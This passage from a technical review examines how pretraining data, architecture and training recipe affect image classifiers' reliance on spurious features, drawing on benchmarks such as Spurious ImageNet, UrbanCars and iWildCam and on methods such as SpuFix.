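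Changing the objective worked better. In their own method, one of the two altered copies of each image passes through a version of the network with the smallest weights removed from its last layers, so the network has to learn features that survive this pruning. On CelebA, WGA rose from 77.5% to 83.1%, slightly above the supervised network trained on the same images. They report a bigger gain on MetaShift, to a WGA of 79.6%, but also an average accuracy of 70.1%. A classifier cannot be more accurate on its worst group than on average, so these two figures cannot describe the same classifier.

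### Which properties of the data carry over

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic changes to pretraining data in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained standard convolutional networks on altered versions of ImageNet and other collections, then fine-tuned them on iWildCam, a dataset of photos of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras in the wild. One test set contains images from the same cameras as the training images but on different days, and the other contains images from cameras at new locations.

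This test uses a natural distribution shift and has no labelled spurious groups. A classifier will do badly at a new location if it links a species to the scenery in front of one camera, but also if it can't cope with new lighting, and the test does not distinguish between these two causes.

The outcome is not WGA either. Across many networks, the score on new cameras rises in a straight line with the score on familiar ones. Effective robustness is a network's distance above such a line:

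$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=S_{\text{new}}(f)-t\big(S_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

Here S is the F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts rare species as much as common ones, and t gives the score that the line predicts on new cameras. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lie well above the line for networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues looked for the properties of ImageNet that produce this gap.

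| What they changed | Comparison | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Subsets of ImageNet and iNaturalist | Falls with fewer images; 25,000 still help a lot, 5,000 hardly at all |
| Fineness of the labels | 1,000 classes merged into as few as 5 | Falls slightly at 232 classes and again at 17; 5 classes still beat no pretraining |
| Subject of the labels | Only animals or only objects, about 600,000 images each | None |
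| Classes or images per class | Four times as many of one or the other, same total | None |
| Variety within each class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses per class, same total | None |
| Source | ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs | None |
| Synthetic images | Fractals, or pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion | Fractals help much less; generated pictures match photographs at 150,000 images but fall slightly behind at a million |

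The number of images mattered most, followed by how fine-grained the labels were. The animal result is the most surprising, since the downstream task consists entirely of animals. Very few of the object pictures could have contained an animal, because only 1.1% of images in a sample with multiple labels per image had both an animal and an object label.

That result is compatible with the suspicion that ImageNet-21k does well on Waterbirds because it includes so many birds, since effective robustness and WGA measure different things. Pretraining on animals slightly raised the F1 scores for both familiar and new cameras, and effective robustness leaves out such a joint improvement, while WGA includes it. A backbone that already recognizes many birds can therefore gain WGA on Waterbirds without becoming more robust in the sense that Ramanujan and colleagues use.

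More pretraining data also stopped helping at some point. CLIP backbones pretrained on 15 million to 400 million captioned images, then fine-tuned on iWildCam, lay on the same line as ImageNet backbones. Their scores were higher or lower, but they had no additional effective robustness. This comparison changes the objective along with the data, so it is weaker evidence than the table. The main experiments are also limited to convolutional networks, whereas on Waterbirds a larger pretraining set helped transformers most. Finally, the study sets out to explain the gap between pretraining and training from scratch, but that gap doesn't appear on every dataset. Ramanujan and colleagues report that it is missing on the satellite images.

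The source of the images matters more when there is no fine-tuning. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 on six collections of captioned images, most of which had no more than 15 million pairs. They then tested the models zero-shot on four variants of ImageNet. No collection was best on all four. Stock photos from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches. RedCaps, collected from Reddit, gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

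Nguyen and colleagues found that a network trained on equal parts of YFCC (photographs from Flickr) and LAION (pictures from across the web) was intermediate in robustness between networks trained on each source alone. This held when they used all 30 million images instead of 15 million, so adding a second source can make a backbone less robust to a particular shift than training on the better source alone. Yet CLIP networks trained on YFCC and on LAION were among those that lay on a single line after fine-tuning on iWildCam. Fine-tuning may have removed the difference between the two sources, or iWildCam may not be a shift that reveals it.

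### Camera and compression traces

In the 47-backbone comparison, Ramos and colleagues froze the backbones and trained linear heads to identify the invisible traces that cameras and later processing, such as JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, leave in photographs. The caption-trained backbones were the most sensitive to these traces. Some identified which of six JPEG settings had been used with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for random guessing. Self-supervised backbones generally did worst, and supervised ones varied, with ConvNeXts near the top.

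Such traces can interfere with recognizing the object. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each photo to search for the other one of the same subject. Some backbones found the match almost every time when all the incorrect candidates came from the other type of camera, but the success rate of one of them fell below 85% when the incorrect candidates came from the same camera type as the query. The caption-trained backbones were again most affected.

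Training on captions may not be the only cause of the problem, because self-supervised methods also alter colours and blur images heavily during training, and CLIP does not. Ramos and colleagues separated the effects of captions and augmentation by training a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 15 million captioned images with and without colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. These augmentations greatly reduced both the network's ability to identify processing and the effect of processing on recognition. They reduced the camera traces less consistently. Augmentation therefore explains much of the apparent effect of the objective, though probably not all of it. SigLIP, another caption-trained family, encodes less about JPEG compression than CLIP without using heavy augmentation.

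Stojnić and colleagues found a similar benefit in a supervised ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. Adding the same three augmentations to the usual ones cut its accuracy at identifying JPEG settings from 37.3% to 30.7%. The difference in recognition accuracy between when the JPEG setting pointed towards the right class and when it pointed towards the wrong ones fell from 2.7 points to 1.4. Ordinary accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points. Augmentation can weaken one spurious cue while strengthening another, because blurring suppresses compression traces but cropping can make the background more prominent.

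Augmentation does not remove the link between these traces and the labels or captions in the pretraining data. In LAION, for instance, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds have different exposure times from pictures of kitchens. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between class and JPEG setting in ImageNet using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated categories to 1 for a perfect match:

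$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,\min(r-1,\,k-1)}}$$

Here N is the number of images, r the number of classes, k the number of JPEG settings, and χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if class and setting were unrelated. V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, and they are partly due to chance, because V is rarely zero in a finite dataset with many classes. If class and setting were unrelated, a rough calculation puts V at about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. After allowing for this, the association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k.

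They then compared four architectures (ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts different patch sizes), each pretrained on both datasets. In all four, the ImageNet-21k version encoded more information about cameras and processing, and these traces interfered more with recognition. The two versions differed slightly in training recipe as well as in data. Stojnić and colleagues avoided that problem by recompressing ImageNet-1k. A stronger link between class and JPEG setting also made networks more sensitive to resizing and camera make.

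They found the same pattern when they trained on captioned, unaltered images. They selected three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, with a weak (V = 0.166), typical (0.255) or strong (0.396) association between topic and camera settings, and trained a ResNet-50 on each with CLIP's objective. The network trained on the strong set was the most affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognizing objects. Because the architecture, objective and number of images were the same, this experiment is the best evidence that correlations in the pretraining data cause the sensitivity to camera type.

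A network trained on Stable Diffusion images was about as sensitive to image processing as one trained on real photographs, even though the synthetic images were all saved with the same JPEG settings. The generator had presumably learned to reproduce the processing traces in its own training data.

A larger pretraining set can therefore reduce reliance on one cue and increase it on another. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raised WGA on Waterbirds in the comparison by Ghosal and colleagues, but it made the backbones tested by Stojnić and colleagues more sensitive to compression and camera traces. The size of the trade-off is unknown because the experiments used different networks and measures, and neither camera study reports WGA for groups defined by class and camera. The trade-off would matter most when images of different classes come from different cameras or archives, and it could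 not be detected from a high Waterbirds score.

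## Audits of finished ImageNet classifiers

Many people use a downloaded classifier unchanged to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They add no biased data, so any reliance on spurious features comes from the classifier's pretraining or from its final training on ImageNet. Researchers can measure this reliance by testing the finished classifier on pictures that separate an object from its usual surroundings. They can cover dozens of models in one audit because they don't have to train anything, but the scores reflect the backbone and head together.

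### Building Spurious ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for cues that trigger a class even when the object is absent. They call such cues harmful, to distinguish them from context that only makes a classifier more confident. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Several classifiers label a picture of a feeder with no bird in it "hummingbird", even when a bee is sitting on the feeder and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Accuracy on the hummingbird test pictures doesn't reveal this error, because those pictures are supposed to contain a hummingbird.

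To find these cues, Neuhaus and colleagues split the score that a classifier gives a class into separate contributions. Let φ(x) be the feature vector of image x and w_k the head's weights for class k. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives a vector ψ_k(x), whose entries add up to the class score apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions v_1, v_2 and so on along which these vectors vary most among the training images of the class. Direction l contributes

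$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)=\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\,\big[\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big]_j\Big)$$

to the score, where ψ̄_k is the average of ψ_k over the class and the subscript j picks out the j-th entry of a vector. One of the directions for "hummingbird" responds to feeders.

The analysed network was an adversarially robust ResNet-50, trained to withstand small, malicious changes to the pixels. With such a network, a program can adjust the pixels of a plain grey image to increase one contribution and produce a recognizable picture of whatever the direction responds to. With an ordinary network, the same process would produce meaningless noise.

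For each class, they generated pictures for the 128 directions with the most variance and kept the ten that the network most confidently assigned to the class. A machine learning researcher then viewed each one beside the five training images with the largest contribution, along with heat maps of the pixels responsible. The researcher counted a direction as spurious if all of these centred on something other than the object. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. A second person then checked the results, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

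The Spurious ImageNet dataset covers 100 of these features, each from a different class. For each feature, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for 75 that show the feature without the object. Two people had to agree that the object was absent, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class anyway. The resulting 7,500 images are real photographs, unlike the pasted composites in Waterbirds.

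A classifier's score on the dataset is its spurious mAUC, the mean over the 100 classes of an area under the curve:

$$\text{mAUC}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k}\Pr\left[p_k(x)>p_k(x')\right]$$

Here p_k is the probability that the classifier gives class k, x is a random ImageNet validation image of that class, and x′ is a random image that shows only the class's spurious cue. For "hummingbird", every validation image of a hummingbird is paired with every image of a feeder or red flower, and the score is the fraction of pairs in which the hummingbird image gets the higher hummingbird probability. A classifier that always ranks the class image higher scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The robust ResNet-50 scored only 0.279 on "flagpole", so it usually gave a higher flagpole probability to a flag without a pole than to an actual flagpole.

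### ImageNet-21k and captioned images

Ten of the audited models come in two versions, one trained only on ImageNet-1k and one pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. For five of these, Neuhaus and colleagues also scored the ImageNet-21k classifier before fine-tuning, when its head still covered all the ImageNet-21k classes.

| Model | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k classifier |
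|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ViT-B AugReg | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.845 | 0.905 | not tested |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.848 | 0.907 | not tested |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.867 | 0.919 | not tested |
| DeiT3-L | 0.863 | 0.895 | not tested |
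| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | not tested |

AugReg is a pretraining recipe with tuned augmentation and regularization. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the final score by 0.055 on average. Nine of the ten models improved, by 0.032 to 0.107, and DeiT3-S did not. Some of the gain may come from differences in image resolution, which the table doesn't always list. In three pairs of models that seem to differ only in resolution, the higher resolution added about 0.02 to the score.

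Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the gain to the labels in ImageNet-21k, which has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network trained on it therefore has to tell a flag from a flagpole. This explanation applies most directly to the last column of the table, because a head with a "flag" class can label a picture of a flag correctly. Fine-tuning removes that class, but the five models kept between 54% and 83% of their improvement over the ImageNet-1k version, so most of the gain must come from the features rather than the longer list of labels.

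Neuhaus and colleagues measured 14 models both before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, which lowered the scores of 12. The other two, both Swin transformers, rose from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898. The paper lists Swin among the models that got worse, which is inconsistent with the scores it reports.

Pretraining on far more images, with captions, did not improve scores more than pretraining on ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt-L, pretrained with CLIP's objective on about two billion captioned images from LAION-2B and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, scored 0.858, or 0.879 with larger images. Its improvement was between 50% and 70% of what the same architecture gained from ImageNet-21k, which has about 13 million images. ConvNeXt-B gained about two thirds as much from captioned images as from ImageNet-21k. The difference was smaller for large transformers. A CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.912,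 and a ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.914. The version of the much larger EVA-G that used LAION-400M, a smaller captioned dataset, did no better, scoring 0.911.

Unlabelled images can also help. In Noisy Student training, one network labels a large set of them and a second network learns from those labels under heavy augmentation. With 300 million extra images from Google's JFT collection, this raised EfficientNet-B5 from 0.829 to 0.924, the highest score of any audited model with a 1,000-class head. The larger B6 and B7 reached only 0.875 and 0.907 with the same method, and nobody has explained why the smallest of the three gained the most.

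### Architecture and training recipe

In this audit, transformers had no strong advantage over convolutional networks. Among the models with 1,000-class heads, two BEiT transformers scored 0.921, just behind EfficientNet-B5, and the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-H followed at 0.919. The disagreement over how the two families compare on Waterbirds does not arise here.

Model size had little effect among models trained only on ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L scored about the same, as did EfficientNet-B5, B6 and B7 (0.829 to 0.834). More accurate models tended to score higher, with large exceptions. ResNet-50 scored 0.851 with 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet, while ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same design, scored only 0.748 with 82.8% accuracy.

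That gap of 0.103 is nearly as large as the biggest gain from ImageNet-21k. Depth alone is unlikely to have caused it, because the audited ResNets came from a public library whose models were trained with many different recipes. An accuracy of 81.2% is about five points above what a ResNet-50 reaches with the original recipe.

MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, measured how many of the 75 pictures a classifier wrongly labels as the absent class. They tested six classes and included PyTorch's older and newer weights for ResNet-50, which allows a comparison with the architecture fixed.

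| Class | ResNet-50, older weights | ResNet-50, newer weights | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B AugReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 60% | 37% | 93% | 33% |
| Freight car | 73% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
| Fireboat | 67% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Gondola | 49% | 73% | 99% | 51% |
| Flagpole | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Koala | 48% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

With the newer weights, the network was much less likely to mistake a feeder for a hummingbird but much more likely to mistake a canal-side house for a gondola. The average over the six classes hardly moved (65% with the older weights, 69% with the newer). A training recipe can therefore alter which cues a classifier relies on without much change in its overall reliance, and a single mean such as mAUC would not show most of the difference.

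### SpuFix

The contributions α also suggest a repair, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. If S_k is the set of spurious directions found for class k, the corrected class score is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

A feeder can then no longer raise the score for "hummingbird", but the rest of the score stays the same. The method needs no retraining or new labels. To apply it to another classifier, the program uses the class's training images to find the direction in the new feature space whose contribution varies most closely with the original one. It then subtracts the positive part of that contribution in the same way.

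SpuFix raised the robust ResNet-50's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. It helped 95 of the 100 classes, and the score for "flagpole" rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Because the benchmark and SpuFix both depend on α, some of this gain might be circular. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten pictures for each of three classes without using α or any classifier to select them. With SpuFix, the number that fooled the network fell from six to three for hummingbird, from eight to four for gondola, and from seven to none for flagpole. The sample is small, but the effect is evidently not just a product of how they built the benchmark.

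Ordinary classifiers gain much less. ResNet-101 rose by 0.047, the transformer-like VOLO-D5 by 0.025, and most others by 0.02 or less, nearly always with a negligible loss of accuracy. For the ten models in the table of matched versions, SpuFix added about 0.01 on average to the ImageNet-1k version, while pretraining on ImageNet-21k added 0.055. The choice of backbone therefore mattered more than the mitigation method here, whereas the reverse was true of DFR on CelebA. However, SpuFix is a light intervention that removes only the cues on its list, as they appeared in one ResNet-50, while DFR refits the whole head to balanced data.

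Removing one cue can also leave a classifier relying on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) showed this with ImageNet-W, a test that adds a watermark to ImageNet pictures. When several shortcuts were present, models performed poorly regardless of their training set, architecture or form of supervision, as did methods designed to combat shortcuts.

### Selection effects and hidden errors

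Spurious ImageNet includes only images that fooled at least two of four classifiers: the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. This selection could unfairly lower those four models' scores. However, ConvNeXt-L scored the same as ConvNeXt-B, and EfficientNet-B6 and B7 scored about the same as B5, which suggests that the four were not singled out. The selection could still have lowered the scores of whole model families, because networks with similar designs and training recipes probably make similar mistakes.

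MaungMaung and colleagues' generated pictures show how much selection can change a ranking. For each of the six classes, they picked six pictures that fooled all four of their own classifiers and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to make more like them. ViT-B was fooled least often of the four on the original pictures, 58% of the time on average, but most often on the generated ones, at 92%. That was slightly above the robust ResNet-50 and well above the other two. The generated pictures may contain artefacts that affect transformers in particular, but requiring the pictures to fool all four classifiers also selected the examples on which ViT-B was weak.

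Test sets built around the errors of ImageNet-trained models may give CLIP models an unfair advantage. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* points out that these test sets capture the spurious features of ImageNet. They may miss spurious cues that CLIP learned from captioned web images.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many pictures, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. It could label every picture of a feeder "hummingbird" and still have an AUC of 1 if it gave every picture of a real hummingbird a slightly higher probability. ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", whose spurious cue is handwriting, but it labels more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill". Its AUC for "puck" is 0.69, and it labels every picture of ice hockey players "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the model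 never learned what a puck looks like, because the puck is tiny or invisible in most of the training pictures.

Later studies have used the dataset mostly for other purposes. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses its pictures to test whether a program can recognize that an image belongs to none of the known classes, with the small DINOv2 as one of the backbones. Those scores aren't comparable with mAUC. *SpurLens* (2025) tests language models that accept images, using the same 100 classes but its own cues and pictures. In a further test, one such model, Qwen2-VL, described everyday photographs in detail. It mentioned an absent target object in 8.8% of the pictures with strong spurious cues and in 1.4% of those with weak ones. Reliance on spurious cues evidently extends beyond classifiers with a fixed list of classes.

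### Ranking images by their spurious cues

The spurious cue for flagpole fooled every classifier in the six-class comparison almost every time, while the cue for koala fooled each of them about half the time or less. In a much larger audit of 89 ImageNet models, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also found that the effect of spurious cues varied far more between classes than between models.

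Their method does not need pictures without the object. It ranks the pictures within a class by how strongly they show the class's spurious cues. The measurements come from the neurons in the last hidden layer of an adversarially robust ResNet-50. For each class, human annotators had looked at the five most important neurons and marked those that respond mainly to something other than the object. If N_k is the set of marked neurons for class k and r_i(x) is the response of neuron i to image x, the spuriosity of the image is

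$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|N_k|}\sum_{i\in N_k}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ik}}{\sigma_{ik}}$$

where μ_ik and σ_ik are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's response over the class. A high value means that the picture shows the usual cues more strongly than most pictures of its class. The spurious gap of a model f on class k is then a difference in accuracy:

$$\text{gap}_k(f)=\text{acc}_k(f;\text{highest-ranked images})-\text{acc}_k(f;\text{lowest-ranked images})$$

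Even the best models were less accurate on pictures with weak spurious cues than on pictures with strong ones. In some classes this gap was negative, because the cue was associated with a different class and the models did better without it. The gap can overstate reliance on the cue if the pictures with weak cues are also harder for other reasons, such as a partly hidden object. Spurious ImageNet avoids this problem by using pictures that contain the cue but not the object.

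Moayeri, Wang and colleagues tested whether different models have the same weaknesses by correlating the models' gaps across classes. The average correlation between two models was 0.69. The researchers concluded that training data influences a model's bias far more than training method does.

The correlation shows that biases are widely shared across architectures and training methods. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training data, because nearly all 89 models were trained on ImageNet, and a study that hardly varies the data can't measure how much the data matters. The models were also tested on the same pictures in the same order, so anything that makes a class's low-ranked pictures hard would raise the correlation.

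The training method could also still have a large effect with a correlation of 0.69, because one model's gaps account for only about half of the variation in another's. For example, the error rates of the two sets of ResNet-50 weights on the six Spurious ImageNet classes correlate at about 0.71, but they differ by more than 20 points for both hummingbird and gondola. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of bias, since it would be perfect if one model's gaps were exactly twice as large as another's.

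Spurious ImageNet allows a more direct test because it includes models with different pretraining data. Adding ImageNet-21k changed mAUC by 0.055 on average and by 0.107 at most. Among ordinary models trained only on ImageNet-1k, which differ in architecture and recipe, mAUC ranges from 0.748 to 0.882. The range of a whole collection isn't quite comparable to the differences within pairs, but some single steps are also large. ConvNeXtV2, which adds a self-supervised training stage to ConvNeXt and changes its layers, scored more than 0.04 higher than ConvNeXt on the same data. The data seem to determine which classes have a problem, but these figures do not support the claim that data affect its severity far more than training method does.

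*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares three vision transformers on ImageNet, one trained with supervision and two with the self-supervised methods DINO and MAE. The test removes one patch of an image at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. If patches away from the object have a strong influence, the network is relying on spurious features. The training method made a substantial difference even with the same architecture, and the DINO network relied most on the object. In many examples, DINO and MAE picked out the relevant patches and the supervised network did not.

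### CLIP and adversarially trained models

In the introduction to *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues call the CLIP models the most biased of the 89 and the adversarially trained models the least biased, but they report the opposite in their results section and two appendices.

Switching between the accuracy gap and effective robustness can reverse such a ranking. Suppose that one model gets 90% of the high-ranked pictures right and 75% of the low-ranked ones, while a weaker model gets 60% and 48%. The weaker model has the smaller gap, 12 points against 15. But if other models with 60% on the high-ranked pictures typically get 52% on the low-ranked ones, the weaker model does worse than its accuracy predicts, so its effective robustness is negative. This matters most for adversarially trained models, because adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

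The results section and the appendix on effective robustness give the same order, so that doesn't seem to be the explanation here, and the introduction is more likely to be wrong. On Spurious ImageNet, too, adversarially trained networks score lowest, with 0.630 and 0.651 for two robust ResNet-50s. Neuhaus and colleagues used the first of these to find the spurious features and select the pictures, which may have lowered its score. The second comes from a different research group and was not used in the selection. However, both have an ImageNet accuracy below 60%, so their low scores may partly come from poor object recognition.

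If the results section is right, CLIP's small gaps are some evidence that training data matters, since CLIP learned from captioned web images. But CLIP was also trained with a different objective, and the neurons that define the ranking come from a network trained on ImageNet.

### Object size and position

Puck is an extreme case of a general pattern. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collects 15 ImageNet classes with very strong spurious cues. Objects in these classes were smaller and further from the centre of the image than objects in ten everyday classes, and models relied far more on the surroundings.

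Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied the size and position of objects in ImageNet pictures. These objects are usually near the centre and fill about half of the picture on average. To build Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut out the rectangle around each object and used a program to fill the hole with plausible background. They then resized the rectangle and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner, onto its own background or one from another class. The object covered 6%, 14% or 25% of the picture.

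The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and in four of the twelve conditions. The ResNet-50 in the second row comes from the main benchmark, and the next two come from a separate test of augmentation.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | 25%, centre, own background | 25%, centre, other background | 25%, corner, other background | 6%, corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, ImageNet-21k | 85.9% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 60.9% | 15.0% |
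| ResNet-50, main benchmark | 80.2% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 76.1% | 65.9% | 46.6% | 46.6% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, heavy augmentation | 80.3% | 72.9% | 45.1% | 36.4% | 4.5% |
| ViT-Base, CLIP | 81.9% | 71.3% | 46.4% | 47.9% | 5.6% |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 45.5% | 44.4% | 3.3% |
| Hiera-Base, MAE | 84.5% | 74.1% | 47.3% | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| MViTv2-small | 83.8% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 37.8% | 1.4% |

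The object's size mattered more than its position, and the background mattered most when the object was small. Putting a centred object on another class's background lowered ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 12 points when the object filled a quarter of the picture and by 39 points when it filled 6%. Part of each drop comes from losing the helpful cues in the right background rather than from misleading cues in the wrong one.

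The small objects remain recognizable. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve conditions, and its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of another class's background rose to 54%. No ResNet-50 in the table exceeded about 7% in that condition. Some of the gain might come from learning to spot the edges of a pasted rectangle, so the result probably overstates how well the network would find small objects in real photographs.

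Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of accuracy when the object sat in the corner. Hiera and MViTv2 beat the plain ResNet-50 by about eight points on ordinary pictures but trailed it by nearly nine when a large object sat in the corner of another class's background. The CLIP transformer, pretrained on 400 million captioned pictures and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, scored about the same as the plain ResNet-50 in all three conditions with another class's background.

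The three ResNet-50s add to the evidence that the training recipe matters. Heavy augmentation raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by four points but lowered it by ten on pictures of a large object in the corner against another class's background. The ResNet-50 from the main benchmark has the same architecture and training images as the heavily augmented one and matches its accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it did 19 points better on the corner pictures.

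Fatima and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt-Base's lead to its thorough augmentation. This is doubtful, because augmentation hurt their ResNet-50 in the condition with the corner and the other background. ConvNeXt-Base is also the only one of these models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which explains its lead at least as well. The audit doesn't include a ConvNeXt-Base trained only on ImageNet-1k, which would help settle the question.

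ConvNeXt-Base's lead over ResNet-50 also depends on the choice of backgrounds. In a second version of the dataset, Fatima and colleagues pasted nine breeds of dog and a box turtle onto backgrounds with especially strong cues, such as scenes typical of bobsleds or volleyballs. With a large animal in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell to 17.0%, below ResNet-50's 28.6%, but it still led by ten points with the animal in the centre. They had chosen these backgrounds because ConvNeXt-Base could name the missing object from them, which put it at a disadvantage.

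## Zero-shot audits of vision-language models

A zero-shot test uses text descriptions of the classes as the classifier head, so unlike an audit of a finished ImageNet classifier, it involves no final training on labelled photographs. If CLIP mistakes a waterbird in a forest for a landbird, the error must come from pretraining or from the wording of the descriptions, because CLIP was not trained on the Waterbirds training set.

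### Zero-shot scores and later training

A zero-shot score does not predict how a model will respond to biased training data. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) used the same CLIP ResNet-50 features for zero-shot classification and for linear probes trained on each benchmark.

| Dataset | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, WGA | Linear probe, average | Linear probe, WGA |
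|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2% | 36.6% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| CelebA | 81.9% | 74.0% | 94.7% | 11.9% |
| Living-17 | 86.7% | 6.0% | 90.8% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 69.9% | 39.1% | 77.7% | 51.3% |

On CelebA, the probe was 13 points more accurate than the zero-shot classifier on average but 62 points less accurate on its worst group. The zero-shot classifier's average and worst-group accuracy differed by only eight points, which suggests that CLIP had not learned to treat being male as strong evidence against blond hair, but its features made that shortcut easy for a new head to learn. Training instead improved worst-group accuracy on Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose groups are subtypes within a class, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes. Zero-shot accuracy on the worst subtype was only 6%, and ordinary training on the groups, which are about equal in size, raised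 it to 53%.

Zhang and Ré tested 11 models on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy. Nine of the models were CLIP models or a variant called CLOOB, and two were language models. The zero-shot scores are probably somewhat high because Zhang and Ré tried several sentence templates for each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires group labels, which a zero-shot user wouldn't have.

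### UrbanCars and the 194-model study

The largest zero-shot audit uses UrbanCars, a dataset Li and colleagues built for the same study as ImageNet-W. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each picture shows a car pasted onto an urban or country scene, with an urban or country object beside it, such as a traffic light or a cow. The scene and the object are both spurious features. The car, scene and object can each be urban or country, which makes eight groups.

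The training set has 4,000 pictures of each type of car, and each cue independently matches the car 95% of the time (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). Both cues match in about 90% of the pictures and neither does in 0.25%, or roughly ten pictures of each type of car. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures with empirical risk minimization was 98.5% accurate on pictures with the same mix of cues. Its accuracy fell by 8 points when only the scene conflicted with the car, 10 when only the object did, and 61 when both did. Its worst-group accuracy was 20.0%.

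*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models zero-shot on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The models were nearly all of those in OpenCLIP, a public library of CLIP-like models. They came from 16 families, had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and were pretrained on 24 datasets ranging from 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images.

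They measured the relation between each design factor and each score using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Design factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of pretraining images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
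| Patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Every correlation was statistically significant except the one of 0.05. ImageNet accuracy was also only weakly correlated with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.27), compared with 0.68 on CelebA. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

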